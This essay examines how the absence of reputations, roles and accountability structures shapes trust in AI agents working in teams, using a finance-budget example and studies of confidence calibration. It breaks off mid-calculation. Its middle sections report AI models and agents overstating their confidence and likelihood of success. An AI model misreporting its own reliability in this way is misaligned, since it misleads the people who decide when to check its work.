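# Missing social and institutional cues in human-AI teams and their effect on accountability

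## How people in teams come to trust and answer to one another

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose work depends on each other's. Examples include a programmer with a coding assistant and a finance department that hands part of its planning to software. The term does not imply that the software is a full colleague. People judge their human teammates partly by social cues, which are signals in behaviour such as hesitation, tone or apology, and partly by institutional cues, which are facts about a person's position such as a job title, licence, work record or contract. AI systems that do a colleague's work lack many of these cues, or show versions that mean something different. This makes it harder for a teammate to know when to rely on the work and to settle who must answer for a mistake.

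Suppose a finance manager has to approve her department's budget for next year. The draft could come from an analyst six weeks into the job or from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps and can act through tools, accounts or other software. The agent would read the ledgers, query the sales forecast and fill in the spreadsheet. The two drafts would look alike and reach the same total. The manager has no time to rebuild either one from the source data, so she must decide how much to check, and she knows quite different things about the analyst and the agent.

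| What the manager knows about the analyst | The nearest counterpart for the agent |
|---|---|
| He passed an accounting exam | Test scores and documentation from the vendor, probably not on ledgers like hers |
| A former employer vouched for him | Reports from other customers, perhaps about an earlier version |
| He slows down and looks away when she asks about a line he doubts | Written hedges or a confidence score |
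| His job title tells her what he may decide alone | The permissions that the firm's software grants |
| She has seen six weeks of his work | Logs of earlier runs, useful if the underlying model has stayed the same |
| He fears a bad review at the end of his probation | No salary, licence or career to lose; the firm has a contract with the vendor |

The right-hand column is better in at least one row, since a complete log of the agent's queries contains more than the analyst could reconstruct from memory. But the last row has no obvious equivalent, and several of the others hold only if someone keeps them up to date.

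### The grounds of trust

Much of the research on trust at work starts from a definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. This willingness to take a risk is different from actually taking one. A manager might distrust an analyst's draft and sign it anyway because the deadline is tonight. Her decision to accept, check or reject the draft is reliance, which can differ from the trust she would report if asked.

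Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of earlier proposals to three things that a person looks for in someone she might trust:

- Ability (often called competence) is skill within a particular domain. An analyst may earn trust with a technical calculation and none at all with a call to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other person wants to do good to the one trusting, apart from any gain to himself. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to.
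- Integrity is the belief that the other person holds to principles that the one trusting finds acceptable. People infer it from consistent past conduct, from what third parties report, and from whether words match deeds.

The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any of them can undermine trust. Their importance also changes over time. Integrity should matter most at the start, because the manager can learn about it from others before she has dealt with the analyst, whereas evidence of his benevolence builds up only as she deals with him. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general. These propositions are theoretical and were derived from a review of earlier work.

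Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a party whom others perceive as acting "with volition", so it is unclear how far any of this applies to the agent. A manager who sees the agent as an elaborate spreadsheet can have expectations about its output, but on this definition she does not trust it. Being predictable would not be enough to make the agent trusted either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. She is predictable, but people do not want to bring her bad news. Research on technology generally uses a looser definition. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, which does not require the agent to have volition. The committee also complained that too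 many studies treat trust as nothing more than reliance or compliance, and that too few look at the organisation around the AI system.

Mayer and colleagues draw a distinction between cooperation and trust that bears on the last row of the table. People can cooperate without trust when some outside control would punish a betrayal, because the control leaves them little to be vulnerable about. So the manager may accept the analyst's draft because she thinks he is conscientious, or because she thinks a careless analyst would lose his job. Only the first reason counts as trust in their sense. With the agent, she loses the reassurance of the probation review, and better information about the agent's character would not restore it.

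### Trusting someone without a history

Most managers would give a new analyst real work on his first day, and sociologists explain this by institutions. Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues (2017), in *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty*, distinguish three kinds of trust. Process-based trust grows out of past dealings. Characteristics-based trust comes from who the other party is, for instance a shared background. Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements such as certificates, professional rules and contracts, which apply to anyone in the position. A manager who knows what the accounting exam demands does not need to know the analyst himself. The sociologist Lynne Zucker, who co-wrote that paper, had written about such arrangements in 1986. *Call for Submissions* (2022), for an Organization Studies issue on trust in uncertain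 times, cites her for the view that they work mainly by reducing uncertainty.

Institutions should matter most when people have little time to build trust. *Trust and institutions* (Bachmann et al., 2007), a study of relations between firms, identifies two situations where institutional support matters, provided that the institutions are strong and reliable: the early stage of a relationship and cases in which trust must form quickly. Temporary teams, such as hospital trauma teams, are the clearest case. According to the literature reviewed in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez et al., 2026), trauma specialists coordinate rapidly because they share expectations about roles and protocols. An anaesthetist, for example, knows what a surgeon will do next even if they have never met. The same literature reports that these teams can still adapt when a patient does not fit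 the routine.

Shapiro, in *The Social Control Of Impersonal Trust* (1987), describes what lets people trust strangers: norms of conduct, restrictions on who may enter an occupation, policing, and arrangements that work like insurance. But people must in turn trust the examiners, auditors and insurers who run these safeguards. The manager's confidence in the analyst's exam depends on her trust in the examining body. For the agent, she would have to trust whoever tested it, which in the table is the vendor.

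The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose argument Shapiro discusses, held that trust in economic life comes mainly from concrete social relations, and much less from general morality, contracts or authority structures. Shapiro objects that he never defines trust. Möllering (2005) takes a position in between, arguing that established rules, roles and routines can make trust fairly easy, but that it still requires a leap of faith, based on how a person interprets the situation. If Granovetter is right, an organisation could give an agent every certificate and record in the table and its colleagues would still lack most of what they base trust on. The National Academies also hold that trust depends on reputation, and on the informal talk, including gossip, that creates a reputation. Colleagues can gossip about an AI agent too, but what they pass on may no longer be true after its next update.

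One field study suggests that formal procedures can build personal trust. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months, including a nine-month quasi-experiment (a comparison without full random assignment) on a new appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. The new system increased trust in top management by improving how employees saw management's ability, benevolence and integrity, so they seem to have taken the procedure as evidence about the people behind it. The study measured employees' trust in their superiors, and a manager's trust in her analyst may work differently. Still, if the mechanism holds more widely, people might take the rules around an AI agent as evidence about the firm that deployed it and learn little from them about the agent.

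### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Trust concerns what the manager expects before anything goes wrong, while accountability concerns what happens afterwards. People use the word "accountability" loosely, and several of its uses are little more than praise. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives it a narrow meaning that can be checked. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a parliament. The actor must explain and defend what he did, the forum may question him and judge his answers, and the judgement may have consequences for him, such as a penalty or a reward.

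Scholars have disputed whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not actually impose any consequences. They can be informal, like a damaged reputation, or positive, like a reward, and someone other than the forum may deliver them. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can report to a parliament that does.

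This narrow definition of accountability excludes transparency and control in the broad sense, which people often offer in its place. A log of everything the agent did gives a forum material to examine, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to justify what it records. A spending limit in the agent's permissions directs its behaviour in advance and may well prevent harm, but it does not involve anyone explaining their actions to a forum.

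Accountability is distinct from responsibility and liability. Someone is responsible for an outcome if it is properly attributed to them, for praise or blame. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. Some languages barely distinguish responsibility from accountability. Bovens notes in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* (2007) that the rough Dutch equivalents, *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*, both derive from the word for answering.

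Suppose the budget leaves out the renewal of a warehouse lease. The manager signs it, the board approves it, and a bank lends money based on the figures. The analyst is responsible for the omission, and the manager shares that responsibility because a quick comparison with last year's budget would have caught it. The manager is accountable to the board's finance committee, which can call her in, question her and cut her bonus. The analyst is accountable to the manager. If the bank has a claim, the company is most likely the liable party.

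If the agent drafted the budget, the committee can still question the manager and the bank can still pursue the company, but the manager is now the lowest person in the chain who can be called to account. Bovens observes that middle managers in a hierarchy are both actor and forum, answering to those above them and calling those below them to account. The manager can ask the agent why it left out the lease and judge the explanation it produces, and the firm can withdraw the agent's access. But the agent has no bonus or career to lose, so any consequence falls on the vendor, which loses revenue, or on the people who must now do the work.

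There may be too many people who could be held to account for what an AI agent does. A vendor built the agent, an IT administrator set its permissions, and a colleague wrote its instructions. Bovens, who described this problem in public bodies long before AI agents, calls it the problem of many hands and lists four ways a forum can respond. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account. It can hold the person at the top to account and leave the rest to internal discipline. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which he finds hard to square with ordinary moral ideas except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can try to establish what each individual contributed. He considers individual accountability the fairest basis for sanctions, but it also requires the most evidence.

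### Whether having to answer makes people careful

Decades of psychology experiments give mixed support to the common assumption that people take more care when they expect questions. On that assumption, an analyst who knows that the manager will go through the draft line by line should check the leases. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments and organises them by the conditions under which accountability weakens cognitive biases, has no effect on them or strengthens them. Lerner and Tetlock's 2003 chapter presents a framework for predicting which of these will happen, and includes cases where accountability makes matters worse.

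People who expect to answer for their accuracy tend to process information more vigilantly and revise their beliefs better, but accountability works differently when they know which answer their audience would like. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and it could push them towards information that was acceptable to the groups they felt they answered to. Brown found that these effects differed considerably from those in laboratory studies, which is a reason for caution about applying laboratory results to offices. In the budget case, an analyst who knows that the manager has promised the board a surplus has a motive to find one.

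What people must answer for also matters. A manager can judge the analyst by how he arrived at the figures (process accountability) or by whether they turned out right (outcome accountability). The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reports that experimental researchers have stressed the benefits of judging process, and then identifies blind spots in their work. Timing presumably matters too, because an analyst who learns of the review before submitting his figures can still change his mind, while one who learns of it afterward will mostly defend the position he has taken.

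Hall (2015) collects evidence of what some researchers call the dark side of accountability. Some studies have linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations, while others have linked it to higher job satisfaction. The analyst's fear of a bad review, which the agent lacks, therefore doesn't guarantee good work. The fear probably helps when the manager cares about accuracy and asks about method, but it may lead to a worse budget than indifference would if the manager punishes unwelcome numbers.

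### Why a cue carries information

A manager can learn something from a cue only if it is harder or riskier to give when it is false. An incompetent candidate finds an accounting exam harder to pass than a competent one does, and a liar finds it harder to stay consistent under questioning than an honest person does. Anyone can promise that the figures are right, but a false promise is riskier for someone who will lose his job if they are wrong.

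The point has a simple form in probability theory. Let the manager think that a given line in the budget is right with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. She asks the analyst, who says he is sure. If he would say so 90% of the time when the line is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, his answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, which is 3, and brings them to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If he hesitates instead, the multiplier is 0.1/0.7, and her confidence drops to about 36%. Now let the agent write that it is sure 90% of the time whether the line is right or wrong. The multiplier is 1 and she has learned nothing, although the sentence on her screen is the same. (The numbers are invented; how real systems behave is an empirical matter, and training can in principle tie an agent's expressed doubt to its actual errors.)

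Helpfulness works in a similar way. The National Academies' report describes "strain tests", in which a teammate can help only by giving up something, such as time he needed for his own work. Passing one strengthens trust. An analyst who stays until nine to fix his manager's error gives her evidence of his benevolence, because an indifferent colleague would have gone home. An agent that corrects the same error gives up no free time, so its correction, though just as useful, is weaker evidence of how it will act when her interests and its instructions diverge.

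### The claim about AI systems

Chen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that unexpected AI failures are harder to interpret and recover from because AI systems lack the "reputational histories, role expectations, and accountability structures" that help people put a human colleague's errors in context. Without these familiar cues, users rely on whatever signals remain, such as fluent prose or a confidence score, and treat them as evidence that the output is correct.

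Their formal model treats collaboration as a sequence of situations and actions by two partners. Each action depends on the history so far and on a hidden state of the collaborator, written *z*, which includes goals, beliefs and expertise. The manager cannot observe the analyst's *z*, so she relies on his exam, his hesitation and his record as cues to it. She has to infer the agent's *z* from other evidence. The model also sets a standard for success, called complementarity, which a team meets when its joint result is better than either partner would have reached alone.

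The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment. It draws on a two-day workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants from 43 institutions in eight countries, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. Participants answered a survey beforehand, discussed the topics that came out of it in six rotating groups, and wrote summaries from which recurring themes were drawn. The paper does not report how many participants held each view, and the appendix meant for workshop details contains only "TODO".

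For the sentence about reputations, roles and accountability, Chen and colleagues cite four works on trust in automation and AI, published between 1997 and 2020, before there were AI agents built on large language models. The contrast with human teams also has less support than it seems to. They state that people usually keep relying on a capable partner who sometimes errs but withdraw quickly once they suspect deception, yet two of the four works cited for this are about how people react to algorithms. The budget example alone makes it plausible that AI systems lack most of these structures. But the claim that this lack makes their errors hard to interpret is causal, and it needs better support than these citations give it.

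Describing social cues as absent may also be too simple. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review long-standing evidence that people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even when they know they are dealing with computers. Designers can also shape what people expect of a system by giving it a name, a voice or an organisational role. In one experiment they describe, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), participants repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if both cooperate. Each participant played with a human or a bot, and the researchers told some participants the truth about which it was and misled others. Bots elicited more cooperation than humans did, but this advantage vanished when people knew they were playing with a bot. Participants'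 beliefs about their partner therefore mattered separately from the partner's behaviour. If the same holds for the finance manager, she might treat two identical drafts differently depending on whether she believes a person or an AI wrote them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that making people and AI systems work well together is a matter of workflow design, and so a job for organisations rather than for those who train the models. They reply that a model's behaviour changes what users attend to, when they verify and how they delegate. This reply is convincing for social cues like expressed doubt, which training can alter directly, but less so for institutional cues. Training cannot give an agent a probation period, and a firm can decide who answers for its budget without changing the model. An experiment to test the claim would have to hold the draft and its error constant,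 vary what a manager knows about the drafter's record, role and exposure to consequences, and measure how much of the next draft she checks.

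## Confidence and fluency as signals of knowledge

When the finance manager asks the analyst about the warehouse lease, she judges what he knows partly by his hedges and pauses, the detail he gives and how easily he speaks. If he names the landlord, the renewal date and the new rent without looking anything up, she concludes that he has read the lease, but if he pauses, says he thinks it's in there somewhere and moves on to the sales figures, she concludes that he hasn't.

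Confidence and fluency are partly reliable signs of knowledge in conversations between people, because speaking fluently about a subject usually requires knowing it, and people lose standing when they are confidently wrong. There are plenty of exceptions: a practised salesman can talk easily about a product he barely knows, and a shy expert may hesitate over facts she knows well.

A language model can write equally fluent text whether or not it is right. It can describe a lease that doesn't exist as easily as a real one, and with just as many plausible details. Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem by itself. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, points out that the reply is also generated text, and argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This argument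 is about what the training text contains, but researchers can also measure how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Calibration and the decision to check

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the budget and labels each answer "90% sure", but only 70 are right. Checking an answer takes the manager 1 unit of time and always finds any error. If she misses an error, she loses 5 units. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, she loses an average of 5 × (1 − *p*) units by not checking it. Checking is therefore worthwhile when 5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is below 80%.

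At the stated 90% confidence, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is 0.5, compared with 1 for checking it, so the manager checks none of the 100 answers and expects to lose 50. But 30 answers are wrong, and she loses 150. She would have lost 100 by checking them all.

A calibrated figure of 70% would have saved her 50, but she could not have used it to choose which answers to check. Suppose the model instead states 95% on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 33% on the other 40, of which 13 are right. It still gets 70 right in total. She checks only the 40 doubtful answers and misses three errors among the rest, for a total cost of 40 + 15 = 55. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They often measure it by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one.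 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### How well models state their confidence

Recent measurements mostly find that language models are overconfident, with large differences between models and tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the actual age. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the true chance, taken from US life tables, was under 10%. On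 this test, models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25%.

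That last result sounds worse than it is, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21. Falling below the random baseline therefore doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated, but a score worse than 0.25, like Flash-Lite's, does, because no calibrated model can score that badly.

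Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six laboratories, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. It stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

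How much this gap matters depends on the cost of an error. At the manager's costs it makes no difference, because the model's actual accuracy of 82% is just above the 80% threshold below which she should check its answers. With an error rate of 18%, checking becomes worthwhile once a missed error costs about six times as much as a check, but a manager who believed the stated 98% would not start checking until it cost 50 times as much. Between those two values, relying on the stated figure would lead her to skip checks she should make, and the cost of missing a lease renewal could easily fall in that range.

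Agents seem to be worse at predicting whether they will complete a whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after the work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent had less information beforehand. These differences were not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs, which a manager can try for free.

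*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports overconfidence with all three methods tested. It attributes this to an agent's tendency to produce text justifying an action it has already committed to. The paper still finds the confidence scores useful for ranking, so a manager with time to check ten budget lines could sensibly start with the ten with the lowest scores. She should not read a score of 90 as a 90% chance that a line is right without first correcting the score against past results.

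### What people conclude from the wording

Most users never see a probability and have to go by the prose, which strongly affects whether they rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Small changes in wording can matter too, since "I'm fairly sure it's" got 68%. The difference between the two ends of the scale is too large to be noise, but differences between neighbouring phrases may be noise, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

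In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. To measure people's confidence, they showed participants the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The two main experiments had 301 participants in total and used questions from school and professional exams and from trivia quizzes.

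With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The models therefore had usable information about their own errors that their explanations did not include. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and the gap may well differ in size for current systems.

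A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When one person answers another, a long and detailed answer is some evidence of knowledge. In this experiment, the length instead depended on whether the prompt asked for as few words as possible.

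### Learning to discount a confidence signal

Once people notice that a colleague is always overconfident, they can adjust for it, and they can do the same with an AI system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 answers from an AI system. Each time, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the system claimed had the most dots and how confident it was. They said whether the system was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the system's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The system was right half the time, and the researchers assigned each participant to one of four versions of it.

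| Confidence signal | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence meant more errors) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for a system whose confidence was always too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as those with the standard signal. Correcting for the reversed signal was much harder. In that group, 44% failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

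Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the confidence that the system states and *v* is the chance a person gives it of being right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in the stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what the person expected. In the group with the overconfident system, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and *w* rose. On these average values, a person would at first treat a stated 60% as about a 70% chance that the system was right, and by the end as roughly a one-in-three chance. Baseline trust also changed faster after the system's errors than after its correct answers.

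These results are encouraging, but the task was much easier than most office work. Participants got feedback within seconds, whereas the manager may not find out about the lease until the landlord writes in March. The confidence figure was also extremely informative. An ideal observer could have used it alone to judge correctly whether an answer was right 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99. The manager can learn from experience to take 16 points off every confidence figure GPT-5.6 Sol gives, but if nearly every answer comes with the same figure, she can't learn to use it to pick out the wrong ones. Any correction she learns is also reliable only while the model's past performance predicts its current performance.

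### A human voice

A voice interface can restore the pauses and tone that text removes, or at least a recording of them. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) tested how an assistant's voice affects a group. They gave 20 teams, 69 people in all, a 40-minute puzzle about patterns of gems in treasure chests. An assistant called the AI Puzzle Master joined the video call and played recorded clues at fixed times. Half the teams got helpful clues and half got false ones. Within each half, some teams heard an actress and others heard a robotic voice.

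Teams gave the misleading assistant lower trust ratings, and the assistant's voice made no significant difference to those ratings. But teams adopted the assistant's words for the main parts of the puzzle more readily when it sounded human. One team had called the gems "diamonds" for a quarter of an hour, then switched to "gems" as soon as the assistant used the word and kept using it while openly suspecting that the clues were false. Teams were about 1.5 times as likely to discuss an item after the assistant had mentioned it, regardless of the voice or the quality of the clues.

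Members of teams that heard false clues in a human voice disagreed most about how their own team worked, while teams that heard false clues in a robotic voice agreed most. Zvelebilova and colleagues suggest that people easily unite against an obviously artificial nuisance but find it harder to shut out one that sounds human. The explanation is plausible, but each combination of voice and clue type had only five teams, and the statistical test treats the 69 people as separate cases although agreement is a property of a team. The assistant also couldn't reply to anyone, which made it more like a loudspeaker than a colleague. The finding about vocabulary is firmer because it comes from almost 2,000 observations of what people said before and after each clue. It also suggests that asking people whether they trust a system will miss some of its influence on them.

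### Displays of confidence

One remedy is to show users how uncertain the model is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

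None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays didn't change how often people agreed, but made them less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to do fewer searches and open fewer links, so the display replaced the checking it should have prompted. A manager who sees a neat diagram of which budget assumptions are uncertain may feel that somebody has already done the review.

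The experiment does not settle whether calibrated displays would work. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the scores that current methods produce, which are often high for wrong answers. Each display also used a different way of measuring uncertainty. Engineers can improve calibration from outside the model, for instance by adjusting its probabilities against a set of questions with known answers. In the checking example, better calibration would save the manager 50 by getting her to check everything. To save more, she needs a display whose scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

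### Hedges in words

A written hedge is easy to add and needs no new interface. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group answered without AI. The others saw answers from a search assistant that was right on four of the eight. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", and a control group saw the assistant's answers without hedges.

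First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the system from 81% to 75% and raised their accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The groups spent about two minutes per question, with no significant difference between them. However, people in the impersonal-hedge group spent about 23 seconds longer on a hedged answer than on an unhedged one.

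The hedges seem to have improved accuracy by working as a general warning. The researchers chose at random which answers carried a hedge, so a hedge was unrelated to whether that answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%). A general warning helps when the system is wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly waste people's time or lead them to reject correct answers.

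Hedges that follow the model's actual confidence should work better, and Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were then better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, apparently because they lacked the knowledge to find better ones. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The manager can act on a hedge by opening the lease, so she stands to gain more from a good one than these participants did.

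Users benefit from hedging more than they like it. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not lower it. One participant called the system "very non-committal". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of language models also modestly reduced people's preference for a model over a traditional search on medical questions, by 0.29 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues note that expressing uncertainty may improve the work over time even if users like it less in the moment. This creates a problem for developers who train models on users' immediate preferences, because that training would remove the hedges. But according to the studies reviewed in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), only some ways of expressing uncertainty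 help people rely on a model appropriately.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Some designers prefer to change the order of work rather than the signal. A decide-first interface asks the user for an answer or a rough estimate before it shows the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think when they would otherwise just accept the model's answer. The manager might have to write down the rent she expects before seeing the agent's figure. If the two numbers are far apart, she has a reason to check, however confident the agent sounds.

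None of the experiments above tested such an interface, but the medical one suggests that it might protect people's own searching. In the group without AI, 93% of answers drew on the person's own internet search, against 19% in the control group that saw the system's answers. The group without AI was also more accurate (74% against 64%) and faster (1.6 minutes against 2.1). Seeing an answer first apparently stopped people from looking for one. But the system was wrong half the time, and people who always trusted a better one could have beaten both groups.

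The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes to form a view, though it would probably also irritate the people asked to do it. In the checking example, count a rough guess as 0.3 of a check, and suppose that the manager's guess conflicts with 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 14 of the 70 right ones. She checks the 38 conflicts and misses six errors. Guessing adds 30 to the total, checking adds 38 and the missed errors add 30, which makes 98, hardly better than checking everything. If a guess counts as 0.1 of a check, the total drops to 78. On these invented numbers, deciding first is worthwhile for someone who knows the business well enough to guess quickly, but of little use to someone who would have to work out the answer from scratch.

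### Whether human confidence is any better

One objection is that people are poor judges of their own knowledge too. Michael and colleagues call the calibration of human confidence "notoriously poor" and note that people, like the models, are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A likely statistical reason is that difficulty changes how often someone is right more than it changes how sure they feel, which produces this pattern in any noisy judge, human or machine. In *ConfidenceBench*, the one human volunteer scored 0.105, almost the same as the two best models, despite having internet access and a minute per question. One volunteer can't support a claim about people in general, but the result doesn't support the idea that human confidence is far more reliable than that of models.

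The objection is right about stated probabilities. If the manager asked the analyst to give his confidence in each line of the budget as a percentage, his figures might well be worse than a good model's, and she should not reject the model's figures just because they come from a machine.

Calibration studies are less convincing about fluency because they leave out most of the cues a manager uses to judge her analyst. She rarely asks him for percentages. She considers whether he can answer a follow-up question, how much detail he gives and where he slows down, and she knows that he always sounds gloomy about sales. The studies can't show that these cues are worthless. The same habits mislead her when she uses a model, because it can produce a long, fluent answer as easily as a short, hesitant one. An overconfident model can also mislead more people than an overconfident analyst, whose errors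 affect one department, because it can give the same wrong answer in the same assured tone to every firm that uses it.

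## Track records and stable identity

If the finance manager can't judge the agent's draft by how sure it sounds, she can look at how its earlier drafts turned out, as she would with the analyst. The analyst's record helps her predict the quality of his work, because someone whose last six forecasts were close will probably do well with the seventh. It also gives him a reason to take care, since he would lose his good reputation if she caught him padding the figures. A record can still inform people when it no longer motivates the person who earned it, as when a dead novelist's reputation helps readers choose a book.

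### Records as information

Past work is a good guide to future work if the same worker does both in much the same way. The analyst meets this condition fairly well because his skills and habits change slowly. An AI agent may not, because its vendor can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the product's name. Thousands of copies can also run under that name at once, with different instructions and data. Many agents keep no memory between sessions. The analyst who leaves out the lease this year will remember it next year, but the agent may leave it out again unless someone has changed its instructions.

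It is often unclear what an agent's track record describes. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of identity standards, distinguishes between the trained model, the configured agent (the model with its instructions and tools), and the particular process running on a particular machine. If two finance departments shared only the model, and one had written much better instructions, the other could learn little from its good results.

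An update can also invalidate a lot of evidence. Suppose the manager wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one draft in twenty contains a serious error. She needs 59 drafts in a row without one, because an agent with a 5% error rate would produce such a run only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If an update might have changed the error rate, she has to start counting again.

Running many copies of an agent partly makes up for this. The analyst writes perhaps a dozen drafts a year, so the manager will never have 59 recent ones from him. A vendor with a thousand customers could collect that many from its agent in a morning. But the copies share the same weaknesses. Fifty-nine good budgets for firms that own their warehouses are no evidence that the agent handles leases correctly.

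### Reputation as an incentive

The incentive depends on how much someone loses with their good name and how quickly they can get another. In the following illustration, all the numbers are invented. A good name earns its holder 10 in each period, and income one period later counts 0.9 as much as income now. Losing the name for good costs

10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.9³ + … = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

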